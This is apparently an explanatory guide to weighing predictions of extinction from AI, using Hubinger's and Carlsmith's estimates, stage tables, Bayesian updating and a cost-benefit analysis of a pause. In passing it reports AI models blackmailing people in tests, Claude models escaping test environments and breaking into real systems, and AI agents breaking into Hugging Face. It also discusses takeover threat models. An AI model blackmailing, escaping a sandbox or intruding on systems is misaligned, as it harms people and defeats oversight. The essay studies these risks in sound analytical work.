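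This reply is a reason to have an estimate, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. A government would be foolish to adopt one policy at 9% and another at 11%. It would do better to ask whether the same policy makes sense across the whole range of informed opinion. Sometimes it does. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the risk of extinction differed by a factor of eight.

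## How to assess a prediction of doom, step by step

Experts disagree too much for a reader to settle the question by adopting their estimates, but she can break a prediction into its parts and work out what she would have to believe to accept it. Evan Hubinger's estimate is a good one to practise on because it is short, public and has a deadline. *Will AI end everything?*, a talk from 2023, led its audience through a similar exercise, and the most common feedback was that it helped people think about the question themselves instead of deferring.

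### Step 1: fix the outcome, the date and the conditions

The first step is to find the prediction's original words, because retellings can change them. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's percentage to Coxon. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes what Hubinger wrote about AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

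The predicted outcome is extinction, so a future in which people lived on under AI rule would not count. The deadline is September 2036. The ">" sign means his estimate is above 10%, so it could be 11% or 40%. The estimate is his personal view, not an official one from Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

Hubinger stated no conditions, so his 10% figure should already account for whatever companies and governments do about the danger. But Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds the words "without proper safeguards". If Hubinger had meant 10% without safeguards, and there were an even chance of getting safeguards that remove the danger completely, his overall forecast would be 5%.

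Hubinger also did not explain how AI would wipe people out, according to GDN Online. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes people using AI to design biological weapons among the things that "doom" can mean. But since Hubinger said he was worried about superintelligence, he probably meant that the AI would be pursuing its own aims.

The full prediction is that there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill every human being by September 2036 while pursuing aims its developers did not intend. That probability takes into account everything people will do to prevent it.

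This is worth doing before comparing two numbers. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, Paul Christiano has guessed that there is a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of somebody building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. His figure is twice Hubinger's and both cover ten years, but Christiano's ten years start when somebody builds such an AI, which may be decades away, and his prediction requires only most humans to die, not all.

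### Step 2: break it into stages

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that no evidence supports Hubinger's number. Nobody has observed AI causing an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one, whereas epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to study when Covid-19 arrived. Gold is right that the number comes from judgement, and that many people who hear it from a senior scientist will assume otherwise. Splitting the prediction into stages shows which judgements the number depends on, though it doesn't supply the missing data. People know something about a few of these judgements, such as how companies behave in a race.

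Carlsmith did this with six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, and Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Stage, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
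| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

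Carlsmith, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, written for a book of essays, keeps to his later total of more than 10%.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the table. They gave a 42% chance that the world would reach the point where dangerous AI is possible, profitable and much easier to build than safe AI, and he gave 21%. They were less worried overall because they thought people would contain the trouble, so they gave about 0.5% for the three remaining stages together, and he gave 25%. A pessimist and a sceptic with these views could argue about how fast AI is improving without discussing their main disagreement, which is whether people would contain the trouble.

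Small changes to each probability can change the final estimate a lot. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten points would make his estimate 12%, and lowering each by ten points would make it 1.8%. His own high and low guesses gave about 40% and 1%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

The philosopher Leonard Dung uses only four premises and a later deadline, 2100. The first is that it will be possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity. The second is that if it is possible, somebody will build it. The third is that some of this AI will be misaligned. The fourth is that misaligned AI will try to disempower us, because power is useful for many goals. Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity, perhaps by killing everyone. For the four premises together to be more likely than not, their probabilities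 need to average about 84%.

Dung's version is easier to follow, but it contains no separate estimate of whether the attempt would succeed. An AI that is capable of disempowering humanity could try and still fail, just as a boxer who is capable of beating the champion can still lose. The AI might face other AI systems as well as people. The omission is a flaw because Carlsmith gave this stage 40% and the superforecasters gave it 5%.

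Using one word in two senses can also hide a doubtful stage. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Almost any AI will be misaligned in that sense, so a forecaster might reasonably give the premise 99%. But the next premise requires an AI so indifferent to us that it would accept humanity's ruin in order to gain power. Thorstad adds that a goal can be useful without being worth pursuing by any means. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

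Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such models understand what people want, but weak evidence about what they would do.

### Two opposite mistakes

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely, since more things have to happen, but often makes it feel more likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even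 though its scenario could not happen unless the first group's did.

A story in which an AI bribes a technician to brew a virus, releases it at six airports and hunts the survivors with drones is much easier to picture than the bare statement that AI kills everyone, but it is less likely. Writing out the stages helps a reader avoid overrating the story, because she has to give each detail a probability below 100%, which lowers the probability of the whole.

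The method can also produce a probability that is too low, an error Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, and calculated that even odds at each would give him about a 2% chance, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is strong, so his chance of surviving the next is better than even.

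The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose that three safeguards would all have to fail, and that each has a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying gives 12.5%. But the 50% might be an average of two possible worlds, a careless one in which each safeguard fails 80% of the time and a careful one in which each fails 20% of the time. If the two worlds are equally likely:

Chance that all three fail = 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

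This is twice the simple answer, because one failure makes it more likely that we live in the careless world. Nate Soares makes a similar argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He calls 5% "much too low", and his own figure was above 77%. He expects civilisation to respond so incompetently that we would probably fail even if alignment were not all that hard.

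People also hesitate to give any stage 95%, so every extra stage lowers the total. And a long list of stages describes only one route to disaster, when there may be others. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland prefers to ask what has to go right before the world is safe for good, whereas Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong. Suppose safety needs four things, each with an 80% chance. The chance of getting all four is only 41%, so percentages that sound just as cautious now make disaster the likelier result.

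Carlsmith checked his estimate by reducing his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product was again about 5%, though he concedes that he had grown used to his earlier numbers. The superforecasters were less consistent. They put the chance that all six premises were true at 1% when asked directly, about five times what their separate answers imply. It helps to make a direct guess as well when using this method and, if the two answers are far apart, to find out why before trusting either.

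### Hubinger's estimate in four stages

Carlsmith's premises end in disempowerment by 2070, so they don't fit a forecast of extinction by 2036. The table below splits Hubinger's prediction into four stages and gives three sets of invented numbers.

| Stage, by September 2036 | Sceptic | Undecided reader | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a superintelligence | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| It has dangerous aims that nobody corrects | 20% | 40% | 60% |
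| It overpowers humanity | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| It kills everyone | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of extinction | 0.06% | 2% | 10% |

The pessimist isn't certain of anything, and even thinks that an AI that had taken over would probably let some people live, yet he arrives at Hubinger's figure. The undecided reader differs from him by no more than 20 points at any stage but arrives at a fifth of that figure.

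Someone who shares Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of roughly 25% for the last stage must put the chance of a takeover within ten years at 40% to reach Hubinger's figure. Someone who shares Soares's near-certainty about that stage need only put it at about 11%. Hubinger's posts don't make clear which estimate he shares.

### Step 3: update on evidence

The undecided reader now has an estimate of 2%, and she reads that AI models have blackmailed people in a test. As she would with a person's warning, she should multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio:

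Likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false

The test is evidence about whether a superintelligence would have dangerous aims that nobody corrects, but not about whether anyone will build one by 2036. So she should revise only her 40% estimate for the dangerous-aims stage, then multiply the four probabilities again.

Pessimists expected models to misbehave in tests like this, but many sceptics did too, because the tests were so contrived. The table compares this with two other cases, using invented probabilities.

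| Result of the test | Chance if the pessimists are right | Chance if the sceptics are right | Likelihood ratio | Dangerous aims, from 40% | Extinction, from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct that both sides expected | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 44% | 2.2% |
| Misconduct that only pessimists expected | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 76% | 3.8% |
| Good behaviour that neither side expected | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 14% | 0.7% |

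Misconduct that everybody expected should hardly move her, however shocking the transcript is. Even complete certainty about dangerous aims would raise her estimate of extinction only to 5%, because the other three stages would still have to happen. (Later Claude models' perfect scores on the blackmail test are not the kind of surprise in the bottom row. Anthropic had trained them to do better, so both sides would have expected good results.)

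What AI models do outside a simulation is more informative, because fewer sceptics expected it. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and broke into real computer systems. Anthropic said it had deliberately run the models without their normal cybersecurity safeguards and that faults in the set-up had contributed. If pessimists had given such incidents a 70% chance and sceptics 40%, the ratio is 1.75. This raises the reader's estimate for dangerous aims from 44% to 58%, and her estimate for extinction to about 3%.

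She shouldn't multiply by 1.75 again when she learns that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month. Both companies were testing hacking skills with safeguards switched off, which could explain both break-ins, so the second adds less evidence than the first.

It is hard to be honest about what each side expected. Pessimists will claim afterwards that they saw the event coming, and sceptics will call it trivial. It helps to write down each side's probabilities beforehand and to choose claims that an experiment can check. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reworks Carlsmith's premises with evidence in mind. One of its claims is that some AI systems will detect whether they are in training or in use, which researchers can already study.

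Carlsmith applied the rule to himself when the superforecasters gave lower estimates than his. He reasoned that if higher estimates would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried. But he had already thought lower estimates were more likely, so he became only a little less worried.

### Step 4: discount testimony that shares a source

The reader's 3% estimate doesn't account for what insiders believe. Suppose five insiders say the danger is real, and each is twice as likely to say so if it is real than if it isn't. If all five looked into the question separately, their statements together multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32. If they are all repeating one colleague's argument, the reader has heard the same piece of evidence five times.

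| Where the five endorsements come from | Combined ratio | Her estimate, from 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate investigations | 32 | 50% |
| One investigation, plus a little extra from each of the other four people (a ratio of 1.2 each) | 4.1 | 11% |
| One investigation that the other four people repeat | 2 | 6% |

The same five sentences can therefore justify anything from mild concern to a belief that doom is as likely as not. Cascades make the mistake easy to make, because the people who join late look just like the ones who started.

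According to Lichtenberg, Joe Benton called the account in Coxon's resignation posts "broadly accurate". Part of that account was about what people inside AI companies believe. Colleagues are excellent witnesses to that, so each extra one helps. But their opinions on whether AI will kill everyone don't count separately, because they rest on too much of the same evidence.

The overlap extends beyond one company. In his report, Carlsmith thanks Hubinger, Soares, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Katja Grace for input. Anyone who cites all six as separate authorities counts a good deal of shared discussion more than once. Carlsmith also warns that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected" for being worried about it, and that he is too.

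Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a more useful estimate by putting his own probabilities on Carlsmith's premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%, as he explains in the Alignment Newsletter. His estimate is not fully independent, since he used Carlsmith's premises. The same concern applies to sceptics, so five columnists who have all read the same essay on AI as a normal technology don't count as five independent investigations.

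The undecided reader gives the insiders' views a ratio of 2, which brings her estimate to about 6%. The ratio may be too high, because Hubinger presumably based his opinion partly on the tests and break-ins that she has already counted.

### Step 5: ask what would lower the estimate

If nothing could lower someone's forecast of doom, they aren't responding to evidence. Hubinger complains that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which implies that a convincing plan would lower his forecast. But in the posts that newspapers quoted, he doesn't say what result would persuade him that a plan was working.

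*Why AI risk might be solved*, a summary of Christiano's views from some years ago, reports that he expected to change his mind mainly because of evidence from more powerful systems. He would have worried more if an AI had behaved well until it had an opportunity and then turned on people, without causing a catastrophe. So the continued absence of such cases, in systems capable of them, should make him worry less.

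He also thought that early failure to solve a problem is little evidence of how hard it is, because well-defined problems often take about ten years to solve. If he is right, the lack of a plan is weaker evidence that alignment is impossible than it seems, because we might well have no plan yet even if someone were going to solve it in 2031.

A simple rule helps check whether someone is weighing test results fairly. If an AI's misconduct in a test raises their estimate of the danger, good conduct in the same test must lower it, at least slightly. A pessimist who treats misconduct as proof of danger and good conduct as proof of concealment breaks this rule. He can fairly say that a clever AI would pass the test whether or not it was dangerous, but then a pass is almost no evidence either way, and he can't count it as a further reason for alarm. A sceptic also breaks the rule if he dismisses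 every incident as bad engineering but treats every month without one as evidence of safety.

It is also better to judge a prediction against a fixed date. "Within the next decade" moves forward each time someone repeats it, so a speaker could say it every year until 2060 without ever reaching the deadline. For Hubinger's prediction, the date is September 2036. If the risk were spread evenly over his ten years, five safe years would lower his original 10% to about 5%.

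### Step 6: ask what action would change, and what to do

A probability doesn't tell anyone what to do until they know how much an action would reduce it. Suppose that a five-year pause in AI development would cut the risk of extinction by a fifth. Suppose also that it would delay new medicines and so cost 50 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the pause would prevent this many deaths on average:

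| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths the pause prevents | Lives the delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 million | 50 million |
| 10% | 164 million | 50 million |
| 90% | 1.5 billion | 50 million |

At 1%, this pause does more harm than good. Safety research, outside testing and compulsory reporting of incidents are still worthwhile, because they cost far less and needn't delay any medicines. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at only 0.4%, but according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* he thinks it justifies major efforts.

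At 10%, the pause is clearly worth its price. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison flatters AI, if anything, since a nervous passenger can stay at home. America's nuclear regulator aims for less than one seriously damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation, or about 0.1% per reactor per decade. Hubinger's figure is a hundred times higher, for a vastly worse accident. (Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, though, and nobody can do that for a superintelligence.)

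If the chance of extinction is 90%, almost any measure that works is justified, including a halt that lasts for generations, but even a risk that high doesn't justify measures that don't work. If the pause cut the risk by just a hundredth, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of extinction were above about 61%.

With the original numbers, the pause is worth supporting if the probability of doom is above about 3%. The undecided reader at 6% and Hubinger at 10% or more should therefore both support it, and they gain little by arguing over whose estimate is right. The reader's disagreement with someone at 1% matters much more, because that person should not support the pause.

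Private decisions can differ from public ones. A woman of 40 who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing her in the next ten years should keep paying into her pension, because by her own estimate she has a 90% chance of not dying this way. She might also write to her representative, which would take an hour.

### Pascal's mugging

If the possible loss is large enough, arithmetic like this can appear to justify anything. Yudkowsky named the problem Pascal's mugging, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a dialogue about it. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a much larger sum the next day. Pascal thinks it very unlikely that the man will keep his word. So the mugger raises his offer until even that tiny chance, multiplied by the reward, is worth more than the wallet, and Pascal hands it over.

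The objection doesn't apply to probabilities of 1%, 10% or 90%. People insure their houses against fire even though the chance of one in any year is well under 1%, and nobody thinks they have fallen for a trick. The loss in the table is also just the number of people alive today, so the answer doesn't depend on an inflated figure.

It does apply to some arguments about AI. Someone who counts ten thousand trillion future lives will find that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction outweighs the certain death of everyone now living. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on a guess about the distant future and a probability too small to estimate. An equally small chance that the precaution would lead to extinction could reverse that conclusion.

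A 1% estimate can also be a Pascal's mugging if the only reason for it is that nobody can prove the risk is zero. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that we should be uncertain enough to allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that this chance justifies caution because the stakes are so high. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that the starting probability for any single decade should be far below 1%, and that there is little or no evidence to raise it.

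The commenter is right that 1% needs a reason, and "you can't rule it out" isn't one. But the claim that there is no evidence no longer holds. Financial Express reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that AI progress could continue into "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. He has a stake in that being true, so his statement should count for less, but a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 would be wrong because it would leave the estimate unchanged.
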